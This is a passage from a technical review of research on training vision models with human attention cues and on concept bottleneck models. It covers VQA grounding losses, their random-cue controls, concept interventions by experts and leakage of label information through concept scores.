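Nearly all of the gain comes from yes/no questions, where the answer frequencies are reversed between training and test. A model that answers "no" less often will improve on these questions even if it uses the photograph no better than before. On the remaining questions, SCR scored 48.0 per cent with human cues and 45.1 per cent with random ones. The human cues may have prevented some loss of accuracy, but the significance tests covered only overall accuracy, so the difference is only weak evidence that the cues carried useful information.

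Shrestha and colleagues also measured how often correct answers were properly grounded, meaning that the region with the highest sensitivity was among the three that people considered most relevant. Only 29.8 per cent of correct answers met this standard after HINT with human cues, and 19.8 per cent after SCR. These figures were still higher than those for irrelevant or random cues. For HINT, the rank correlation between sensitivities and human scores rose from 0.01 to 0.10 with human cues, but random cues also raised it, to about 0.05.

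The control shows that human cues were unnecessary for the accuracy gain on VQA-CP, so the gain does not prove that HINT and SCR taught the model to use the right regions. The cues did have a small effect on the gradients, and they might still improve accuracy with a different loss or on a different test.

### Matching the gain without cues

If the cues don't matter, some other effect of fine-tuning must explain the gain. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the model forget the answer frequencies it learned in training. Training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points in every version of HINT and SCR, whereas a model that had learned to use the photograph should do well on both the training and test sets. The researchers also fine-tuned on VQAv2, an ordinary dataset where answer frequencies are the same in both sets. Accuracy on its held-out questions fell from 64.4 to 61.3 per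 cent for both methods with human cues.

To test their explanation, they replaced the cues with a penalty that pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero, whether or not it is correct. For an answer with predicted probability $p$ and label $a$ (1 if correct, 0 if not), the loss becomes

$$L = -a\log p - (1-a)\log(1-p) - \lambda\log(1-p).$$

The last term is new. Applying it to a fixed 1 per cent of the training set was enough to reach 48.9 per cent on the test, within 0.2 points of SCR with human cues.

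This result shows that a similar gain is possible without any information about images, but it leaves the mechanism unclear. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives $p = a/(1+\lambda)$. If "no" is right 70 per cent of the time for a type of question, a model that used only the question would settle at probabilities of 0.7 for "no" and 0.3 for "yes" without the penalty, and at 0.35 and 0.15 with $\lambda = 1$, so it would answer "no" either way. The improvement must therefore come from the course of fine-tuning rather than from the point where the loss is lowest. "Forgetting" is a plausible name for this, but the evidence for it is the pattern of accuracies, and nobody in the study traced it through the network.

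### Correct masks on chest X-rays

Viviano and colleagues instead kept the masks correct and varied how training used them, in a study first posted in 2019 and revised in 2021. If better explanations cause better generalisation, methods that improve explanations should also improve generalisation.

The first experiment used synthetic images that contain either one cross or two, and the model had to tell which. In training, a small box sits in the bottom left corner of images with one cross and in the bottom right corner of images with two. The validation and test images reverse these positions. An ordinary network learned the box and scored an AUC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross images in the wrong order.

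Viviano and colleagues compared this network with five alternatives. Two are gradient penalties: the one from Ross and colleagues, and GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask. Another two act on activations. ActDiff adds the term

$$\lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\rVert_2,$$

where $o$ is the activation of a late layer, $x$ is the image and $x_{\text{masked}}$ is a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell the activations of masked and intact images apart, and trains the classifier to make that impossible. The fifth alternative simply trains on the masked images and serves as a control, since it uses the same masks without constraining any explanation or activation.

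On the crosses, all five methods stopped the network from relying on the box, but the two gradient penalties trained unstably and never reached the best accuracy. The network trained on masked images classified well even though its map still highlighted the box.

The first real task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health. In training, 90 per cent of the sick patients came from one collection and 90 per cent of the healthy ones from the other. The test set reversed this. Earlier work had found that models trained on these collections often rely on the patient's shoulder, so the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. The table shows averages over ten runs. Overlap measures how closely the input-gradient map matches the mask.

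| Training method | AUC, site shortcut | Overlap, site shortcut | AUC, no shortcut | Overlap, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.46 |

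ActDiff and GradMask improved both the map and the classifier here. But training on masked images gave the best classifier, even though its overlap was slightly lower than with ordinary training. The gains are also small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.05 for ordinary training and 0.09 for masked images. When there was no shortcut to remove, GradMask still improved the maps but hardly changed accuracy.

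The second real task was the pneumonia test described earlier, where GradMask produced the best maps but ActDiff produced the best classifier. On this task, the adversarial method raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.62 without changing the overlap. Across individual runs, overlap rose with AUC on the synthetic images but not on either set of X-rays, whether the maps came from plain input gradients, integrated gradients or occlusion.

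These experiments show that an attribution map concentrated on the expected region is not a reliable sign of good generalisation. The information in the masks may still have been useful, since several methods that used it handled the shift better. But the experiments did not include a version with random masks, so they cannot show whether that information caused the gains.

The gains also depended on a validation set that reversed the shortcut as the test set did. Viviano and colleagues used this set to choose the strength of each penalty. They then repeated the experiment with validation images that kept the shortcut, set every strength to 1 and ran each method five times. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff scored 0.33, below ordinary training's 0.37, and no method reached 0.5. On the heart task, masked images (0.78) and GradMask (0.74) still improved on ordinary training (0.64). Viviano and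 colleagues therefore recommend validation data from a different environment, even if nobody knows exactly how it differs.

### A method that needs correct cues

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accept the criticism of HINT and SCR but show that human cues can help when the training loss uses them in other ways. Their method adds four terms to the ordinary loss. Take a question about the colour of a ball, where people have marked the ball as the only relevant object:

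- The model should still answer correctly when every object except the ball is hidden.
- When only the ball is hidden, the model should spread its probability evenly over all answers.
- The attribution to every other object should be zero.
- The model's attributions as a whole should resemble the human scores.

Hiding an object means replacing its vector with one whose entries are all −1. The first two terms constrain what the model does when objects are hidden, which HINT and SCR do not do.

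They tested UpDn on three datasets, each with a shift in answer frequencies. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks, GQA has photographs with annotated objects, and VQA-HAT has photographs with human attention maps. On VQA-HAT they left out yes/no and number questions, so a model could not gain by answering "no" less often. They chose settings on validation data without the shift, which avoids the problem in the X-ray study. The table shows percentage accuracy on the shifted test sets.

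| Training method | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Hiding random objects | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS, human cues | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random cues | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS improved on every dataset and raised accuracy on test questions without the shift by 1.2 to 3.0 points, which forgetting the training frequencies would not do. The method did worse than ordinary training when it used random cues. The same pattern appeared with LXMERT, a larger pretrained model, where human cues raised accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test from 73.8 to 74.8 per cent and random cues lowered it to 71.8.

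However, the gap between human and random cues exaggerates the value of the human information, because random cues can harm the model. They can train it to name the ball's colour when the ball is hidden, or to be uncertain when the ball is visible. Hiding random objects while keeping the correct answer is a fairer comparison, and this alone gave 2.3 of the 7.0 points that VisFIS gained on CLEVR-XAI. The other 4.7 points are better evidence that the human cues helped. The corresponding differences were 3.2 points on GQA and 1.9 points on VQA-HAT.

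On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS made the model more accurate but its attributions less human-like, much as in the X-ray study. The rank correlation between the model's attributions and the human scores was 0.29 after ordinary training and 0.23 after VisFIS. When Ying and colleagues used only the term that aligns attributions with human scores, the correlation rose to 0.37 and accuracy rose to 41.6 per cent, still below the full method's accuracy.

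Ying and colleagues argue that an attribution's agreement with people matters only if the attribution is faithful, that is, if it correctly identifies what the model uses. They measured faithfulness by keeping or removing the objects with the highest attributions and recording how the model's confidence changed. Across 4 million predictions, answers with faithful attributions were correct about 90 per cent of the time when the attributions also matched the human scores, and about 12.5 per cent of the time when they did not. For unfaithful attributions, agreement with people had almost no relation to accuracy. This would explain why a bad classifier can produce a better-looking map, although they note that the correlation may not be causal.

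A later experiment with language models found a benefit from random text and a further benefit from correct explanations. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) compares models fine-tuned with written explanations, with various kinds of random words in their place, and with no explanations. Most kinds of random words improved classification, but words drawn at random from a dictionary did no better than no explanation on several datasets. Coherent explanations did best throughout. These explanations were training text rather than constraints on the model's gradients, so the experiment is only an analogy.

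### Missing objects and tests that do not need the image

Human cues can also fail because of faults in the data. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, checked whether the objects that people marked as relevant were present in the model's input. The object detector often misses or misidentifies objects, and only 30 per cent of the GQA training questions they used came with all the relevant information. The usual way of matching human marks to detected objects, by location alone, added more errors. It labelled an average of 5.4 detected objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 matched the marked objects in both location and identity. A loss based on these labels can train a model to answer "cow" from an object that the detector has identified as something else.

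Reich and Schultz repaired the training data by adding missing objects and correcting wrong ones, then marked objects as relevant only if they matched in both identity and location. They left the test inputs as the detector produced them. The table gives UpDn's accuracy (%) on shifted test questions for which the detector had found every relevant object.

| Additional loss | Ordinary training inputs | Corrected inputs and cues |
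|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 62.5 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 64.3 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 68.8 |

Correcting the inputs improved results by 6.6 points without a grounding loss. Adding HINT or SCR gained less than 2 more points, while adding VisFIS gained 6.3. When the cues for the corrected inputs came from location alone, VisFIS fell from 68.8 to 66.4 per cent, HINT from 64.2 to 63.4 and SCR from 64.3 to 63.9. More accurate cues clearly helped VisFIS but made little difference to HINT and SCR. This test is less extreme than a comparison with random cues. The same corrections also brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, whose annotations cover far fewer kinds of object.

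The tests may also hide the value of grounding. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) examined UpDn on VQA-CP version 2, the dataset on which random cues had matched human ones. The model answered 36 per cent of the questions correctly without relying on the relevant objects and 14 per cent while relying on them. A method could therefore improve grounding on such a test without raising accuracy much, or raise accuracy without improving grounding. This weakens both the evidence against grounding from the null result for human cues and the evidence for it from the original gains of HINT and SCR.

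A proposed test called GQA-AUG keeps the question but changes the relevant object in the model's input. If the question asks which animal is present, a cat might be replaced with a dog or a bird, which changes the correct answer. UpDn got 16 per cent of these altered questions right, and fewer than 4 per cent of all its answers were correct without proper grounding. Training on corrected inputs raised its accuracy to 64 per cent, although the frequency of answers in the training set stayed the same. The experiment did not include models trained with HINT, SCR or VisFIS, so it does not show whether those losses would help on a test that requires using the image.

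## Training a layer to predict named concepts

The human cues in the previous section marked the relevant part of a photograph. A concept label instead records what the photograph shows, such as a bird having red wings, without marking where the wings are. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one layer of a network to predict a list of these labels and made the final prediction depend only on that layer.

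Researchers were already using this design by 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but networks trained directly from pixels to labels soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues wanted to know whether a modern network could have a concept layer without losing accuracy, and whether a person could then improve its predictions by correcting the concepts it had predicted.

### Three ways to train the two parts

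The model has the form $\hat y = f(g(x))$. The input $x$ is an image represented by $d$ numbers, $g$ turns it into a list of $k$ predicted concepts $\hat c$, and $f$ turns that list into the predicted label $\hat y$. To convert an ordinary network, one resizes a layer to $k$ neurons and adds a loss that trains each neuron to predict one concept. Every training example must include its true concepts $c$ as well as its label $y$, but the finished model takes only the image as input.

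Let $L_Y$ measure the error in the label and $L_C$ the error in a single concept. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- The independent bottleneck trains the parts separately. It chooses $g$ to minimise $\sum_{i,j} L_C(g_j(x_i), c_{ij})$ and $f$ to minimise $\sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)$, where $i$ runs over examples and $j$ over concepts. During training, $f$ receives only true concepts.
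- The sequential bottleneck trains $g$ in the same way, then trains $f$ on its predictions by minimising $\sum_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i)$. This lets $f$ adapt to the mistakes that $g$ makes.
- The joint bottleneck trains both parts at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the joint bottleneck becomes an ordinary network, which Koh and colleagues call the standard model. As $\lambda$ grows very large, the joint bottleneck becomes the sequential bottleneck.

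### Knee X-rays and birds

The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of people with arthritis or at risk of it. The dataset covers 4,172 patients and has 36,369 data points, each showing one knee at one visit. The label is a severity grade from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts are radiologists' scores for features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Two knees with the same grade can have different concept scores.

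Radiologists scored most of these features only for patients who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee at some visit. Following earlier work, Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else, so a zero can mean that nobody scored the feature. The concept scores may therefore contain some information about the grade that isn't visible in the X-ray.

The bird data consist of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wing is black. The original annotations were noisy because each came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. For example, if more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow got that label. This removes a lot of noise, but it also gives all photographs of a species the same concept labels, even photographs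 that show a young bird with different plumage.

### Accuracy with and without a bottleneck

The table shows errors on held-out images. The X-ray grade error is the root mean square error (RMSE), the typical distance between the predicted and true grade. The X-ray concept error is also an RMSE, measured in standard deviations of each concept. The standard model's concept errors come from linear probes that Koh and colleagues fitted to its activations after training.

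| Model | X-ray grade error | Bird species error (%) | X-ray concept error | Bird concept error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 | 0.529 | 3.4 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 | 0.527 | 3.4 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.543 | 3.1 |
| Standard model | 0.441 | 17.5 | 0.680 | 9.3 |
| Multitask model | 0.425 | 16.2 | – | – |

On X-rays, the sequential and joint bottlenecks were slightly more accurate than the standard model. On birds, the standard model was more accurate than every bottleneck, although joint training closed most of the gap. The bottlenecks also predicted concepts much better than the probes did, so when the important concepts are known in advance, training a model to predict them works better than probing for them afterwards.

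The multitask model had the lowest error on birds. Its last shared layer feeds one output that predicts the species and an auxiliary output that predicts the concepts. The concept labels can improve the shared layers, while the species output can still use any other information in the photograph. A bottleneck model predicts the species only from the 112 attributes. This difference probably explains the multitask model's advantage, but Koh and colleagues did not train a version with shuffled concept labels, so some of the gain over the standard model could come from having an extra task of any kind.

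The multitask model is more accurate, but a user who can read its concepts cannot correct its species prediction by changing them. The model predicts concepts and species in separate branches from the same layer, so changing "black wing" to "red wing" on one branch has no effect on the other. A bottleneck model predicts the label from the concepts alone, so changing a concept can change the label.

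### When concepts save data

On X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about 25 per cent of the data was as accurate as the standard model trained on all of it. But on birds, the joint bottleneck was only slightly better than the standard model when data were scarce. Each X-ray in the smaller set still needs ten concept scores as well as a grade. Koh and colleagues argue that this extra labelling can be worthwhile in medicine, because getting a new example may require an invasive procedure, while a doctor already looking at an image can add a few scores quickly.

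To understand when concepts should help, they analysed a simple case in which everything is linear. The input consists of $d$ normally distributed numbers, each of the $k$ concepts is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance $\sigma_C^2$, and the target is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise of variance $\sigma_Y^2$. A model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible prediction from the input. As the number of training examples $n$ grows, the excess errors satisfy

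$$\frac{\text{excess error of the independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2 \, k/d}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}.$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, a target noise variance of 1 and a concept noise variance of 0.1, the bound is $(0.1 + 1 \times 0.01)/(0.1 + 1) = 0.1$, so the bottleneck's excess error is at most a tenth of the standard model's.

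The result follows because the excess error in linear regression is roughly the number of coefficients times the noise variance, divided by $n$. The standard model estimates 1,000 coefficients from a target with a total noise variance of 1.1, so its excess error is roughly $1{,}100/n$. In the bottleneck, the step from inputs to concepts also has 1,000 coefficients per concept, but its noise variance is only 0.1, so it adds roughly $100/n$. The step from concepts to target has the full noise variance of 1 but only 10 coefficients, so it adds at most $10/n$, which brings the bottleneck's total to at most roughly $110/n$.

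The advantage shrinks when the concept labels are noisy. If their noise variance is also 1, the bound rises to about 0.5. The calculation assumes that the input affects the target only through the listed concepts. If an important concept is missing, the bottleneck makes an error that more data will not remove, and the bound no longer applies. The proof also favors the bottleneck by fitting its two steps on separate datasets of $n$ examples each, while the standard model is fit on only one. The X-ray result fits the pattern of a few informative concepts and many pixels, but it does not test the formula because those networks were not linear.

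### Birds on new backgrounds

A concept layer might also protect a model from shortcuts. To test this, Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto pictures of places to make the TravelingBirds dataset. In the training set, each species always appears in its own kind of place, for example robins against the sky. The test set reassigns the places, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains.

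The standard model misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test birds. The joint and independent bottlenecks each misclassified 48.2 per cent, and the sequential bottleneck 49.6 per cent. The standard model's error rate was 14.5 points higher than the joint bottleneck's, although it had been 2.4 points lower on the ordinary photographs.

Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. Each background in the training set identifies a single species, but many species have black wings, and they appear against many backgrounds. The background therefore predicts "black wing" less well than it predicts the species. It still had some influence, because the bottleneck models' concept error was about 7 per cent here, compared with about 3 per cent on the ordinary photographs.

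The researchers call this a toy experiment and warn against generalising from it. Whether a bottleneck is more robust depends on the concepts and the kind of shift, and they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help. For example, if most black-winged species had appeared in forests, a network could have used trees to predict black wings.

Their results also don't show what caused the improvement. They did not report the multitask model's error on TravelingBirds, so the gain could come from training on the concept labels rather than from forcing every prediction through the concepts. They also did not test meaningless concepts, such as a random list of attributes for each species, with each attribute shared by as many species as a real one. Like the real concepts, these random attributes would break the one-to-one link between background and training target. If they protected the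 model equally well, the meaning of the concepts would not explain the improvement.

### How a person corrects a prediction

A concept intervention changes only the values that pass from $g$ to $f$. Suppose a model scores an X-ray 2 for narrowing and 0 for bone spurs, and $f$ adds half of each score to get a grade of 1. A radiologist sees a clear spur and changes the 0 to a 2. The software keeps the narrowing score and reruns only $f$, which now gives a grade of 2. The weights don't change, so the model will make the same mistake on the next similar X-ray.

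The correction changes the model's value for a concept, not the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling caused by arthritis. Reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis, but correcting the model's value to show that the knee is swollen can still improve the predicted arthritis grade, because swelling is evidence of arthritis.

They simulated the radiologist by copying true concept values from the dataset. For X-rays, they fixed the order of corrections in advance, ranking the concepts by how much correcting each improved accuracy on validation images. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

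The independent bottleneck was slightly worse than the others without corrections but the best once all ten concepts were correct. This is expected, since its $f$ was trained only on true concepts, while the $f$ of the sequential and joint models had adapted to predicted ones. Corrections also helped less when $f$ was linear than when it was a small network, although the models had been about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference, but it shows that a model's accuracy on labels and concepts is not enough to predict how well corrections will work.

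Corrections did not help when $\lambda$ was too small. In a joint X-ray model with $\lambda = 0.01$, entering the true concepts slightly increased the error. This could happen if, for example, $g$ outputs ten times the true narrowing score and $f$ divides it by ten. The label prediction is as accurate as before, so only the concept loss penalizes this scaling, and a small $\lambda$ gives that loss very little weight. If a radiologist then replaces the model's 20 with the true score of 2, $f$ reduces it to 0.2. Koh and colleagues report only that the model's concepts matched the true ones less well, so the actual mismatch may have been more complicated.

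The same value of $\lambda$ worked on birds, perhaps partly because $\lambda$ multiplies a sum over all the concepts, so 0.01 gives a total weight of 1.12 to the 112 bird attributes but only 0.1 to the ten X-ray concepts. The two tasks also use different loss functions. A developer therefore has to choose $\lambda$ separately for each task and test it by making corrections.

On the bird task, it was also unclear what number to enter for "yes" when correcting a concept, because in the sequential and joint versions $f$ receives an unbounded score for each concept rather than a 0 or a 1. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the score in the training set for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". When they converted the scores to probabilities before passing them to $f$, corrections worked better, but the joint model's error without corrections rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

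Correcting a model's concept scores can turn a right prediction into a wrong one, even when the corrections are accurate. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test on ImageNet photographs that raised the score of every concept labelled as present. Accuracy rose from 81.7 to 87.1 per cent, because the change fixed 41 per cent of the wrong predictions and made only 2.7 per cent of the right ones wrong. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that changing several concepts at once did more harm than good in some models, because the corrections erased extra information that the original scores had carried.

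### Choosing which concepts to correct

An expert's time is expensive, so it matters which concepts the expert is asked about first. In their bird experiments, Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, but chose the groups at random. Many of their questions were probably irrelevant to the bird in the photograph, and they suggested that later work choose questions for each image.

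Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this by giving each concept a score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{uncertainty} + \beta \times \text{influence} - \gamma \times \text{cost}.$$

Uncertainty is highest when the model gives a concept a probability near 0.5. Influence is the expected change in the predicted label's probability if an expert revealed the concept's value. The cost term accounts for concepts that only a specialist can judge. The system requests the value of the concept with the highest score, updates the prediction and repeats. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from validation data.

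For one bird, a fixed order of questions began with bill shape and wing colour, which the model could already recognise in the photograph. The scoring method selected questions about the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. This method did better than a fixed order on birds, knee X-rays and chest X-rays. The size of the gain is unclear, because the abstract reports 5 to 10 per cent after five questions "over competitive baselines", while the results section reports 20 to 25 per cent over any fixed order.

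Correcting the most uncertain concepts first is a simpler rule that gives much of the benefit on birds. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that halving the error took 12 corrections with this rule and 43 in random order. The advantage was smaller when each correction covered a whole group of attributes, where halving the error took 7 of the 28 groups with the rule and 11 in random order. They also got better results by sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images, which let them use more on the difficult ones.

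No rule was best everywhere. On photographs of skin disease, the most effective practical rule was to pick the concept whose true value would change the predicted label most on average, though it beat random order by less than it did on birds. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) likewise reports that ranking concepts by their potential gain for each image takes fewer corrections than ranking them by a fixed measure of importance.

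Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced $f$ with a few shallow decision trees. Each path through a tree depends on at most three concepts, and a person checks the path that contributes most to separating the species. On TravelingBirds, seven checks made the tree model as accurate as a linear model was after 30. Before any checks, the trees were 47.9 per cent accurate and the linear model 51.8 per cent. The trees also accept yes-or-no values, whereas the linear model needs percentiles like those that Koh and colleagues used, so choosing better checks may not explain the whole difference in the number needed.

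Applying each correction more widely can also save effort. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory of past mistakes. When a new image resembles one that a person has already corrected, the system can flag it or reapply the old correction. This takes up a question that Koh and colleagues had left open. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses one correction to update related concepts in the same image. On a version of the bird data with an incomplete list of concepts, its accuracy passed 90 per cent once every listed concept was correct. On animal photographs, however, the first few corrections made the concept predictions slightly worse overall.

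### When the expert makes mistakes

Nearly all these experiments assume an expert who always gives the right answer, which Koh and colleagues acknowledge makes their results optimistic. The assumption is even stronger for the bird data, because the majority vote makes the "true" concepts describe the species rather than the bird in the photograph. Shin and colleagues give the example of the black tern, which has black underparts in most of the photographs but white ones in some. When the underparts are white, the simulated expert still "corrects" the concept to black, an answer that a person could give only by already knowing the species. With every concept corrected in this way, the error fell to zero on birds but stayed at around 29 per cent on the skin photographs.

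Hidden body parts caused another problem. Koh and colleagues set a concept to zero if the relevant part was not visible, so a bird with a hidden wing was marked as not having a black wing. Shin and colleagues applied this practice to photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. The corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level.

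*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) let the simulated expert answer with a probability instead of a firm yes or no. Even low uncertainty made corrections much less useful, because the models had learned only from firm labels. Training on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

To vary the expert's accuracy under controlled conditions, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (*Measuring What Matters*, 2026) generated pictures of robots whose body parts determine which of two types they belong to. An ordinary network reached 88 per cent accuracy. The table shows the accuracy (%) of a concept bottleneck model whose concepts were exactly those that determine the type.

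| Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Expert who is right 80% of the time | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| Language model looking at the picture | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |

With a perfect expert, the bottleneck clearly outperformed the ordinary network. With the fallible expert, it matched the ordinary network after one correction and then got worse, presumably because later answers replaced values that the bottleneck had already predicted correctly. The language model was also right about 80 per cent of the time, but its answers were useless here because its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. An expert's average accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict how much its corrections will help.

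Even an expert who corrected every listed concept could not make up for a missing one. In another version of the test, the concept list included only the six foot shapes that appeared in training, while 40 per cent of the test robots had other shapes. With every listed concept correct, the bottleneck classified 85.7 per cent of the test robots correctly, about 2 points below the ordinary network. Its accuracy was 92 per cent on robots with foot shapes seen in training, but only 77 per cent on the rest.

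Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested corrections by real people in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs with help from a bottleneck model that classified 70 per cent of them correctly. Seven participants chose to change the model's concepts, making 93 changes, 14 of which altered its diagnosis. Those seven were right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the others.

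In a larger study, 104 people without special expertise played blackjack with advice from a model that read the cards. Making corrections did not significantly improve their play either, although seeing the model's concepts helped compared with seeing only its advice. Those who made corrections followed the model's advice more often, which Furby and colleagues consider a possible sign of too much trust.

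People's changes mostly preserved or improved the accuracy of the concept values, both in the skin study and with a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. This blackjack model's advice then improved or stayed equally good, but the skin model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that people often adjusted concepts that had little influence on the model's prediction. With only twelve experts, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it found nothing close to the large gains that Koh and colleagues obtained by copying correct values from the dataset.

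## Information that leaks through concept layers

A concept bottleneck model predicts its label from concept scores alone, but those scores are real numbers, which can carry more information than a yes or a no. Researchers call this extra information "leakage." It undermines the two main reasons for having a concept layer, which are to let people see why the model chose a label and to let them change the label by correcting a concept.

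A model can separate two classes using a concept they share if its scores for that concept differ slightly between them. Suppose two equally common bird species, A and B, both have red wings, and the model's only concept is "red wing". The true value of the concept is 1 for both species, so that value cannot distinguish them. But suppose the model gives species A a score of 0.91 and species B a score of 0.97, both of which correctly indicate red wings. If the final layer computes $100(\hat c - 0.94)$ from the concept score $\hat c$, it gets −3 for A and 3 for B, which the sigmoid function converts into probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.95 that the bird is a B.

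Joint training encourages this leakage. Lowering species A's score from 0.97 to 0.91, while the other species stays at 0.97, raises the average concept loss by about 0.03 but reduces the label loss from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to 0.05. The total loss therefore falls for any concept weight $\lambda$ below about 20. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for their joint bird model.

### Predicting labels from too few concepts

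In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage in the knee X-ray task by training models that each used only one of the ten concepts. They trained a separate model for each concept under each of the three training schemes. For comparison, they gave a label predictor the true value of the same concept. The table shows the typical error in the predicted arthritis grade, averaged over five runs.

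| Source of the concept values | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With a single concept, the joint bottleneck was almost as accurate as with all ten, and it always predicted the grade more accurately than that concept's true value did. Its one neuron must have carried information about the grade that the concept label did not contain. The other two schemes had accuracy close to that of the true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that training in these schemes does not reward the concept predictors for learning the grade.

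Information can leak through a concept layer even when the concept predictor has no incentive to encode the label. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used sequential training, in which the concept predictor never sees the label. The task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". Accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but the label predictor reached 69 per cent.

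This happens because a concept probability depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A 9 may look a little more like a 4 than a 0 does, so their "is a 4" probabilities differ slightly even though the answer for both is "no". Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" output was strongly correlated (−0.72) with position on the main axis along which the images varied. That position alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

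They then replaced the named concepts with random, meaningless ones. Each was a flat boundary through the space of possible images, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The table shows how accurately a network could tell odd from even among the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, averaged over ten runs.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes/no values (%) | Accuracy from predicted probabilities (%) |
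|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 2 | 65.3 | 71.6 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A network that used the pixels directly reached 99 per cent accuracy, so a bottleneck of 100 meaningless concepts can come within 7 points of an unrestricted network. High label accuracy is therefore no evidence that a concept list suits the task.

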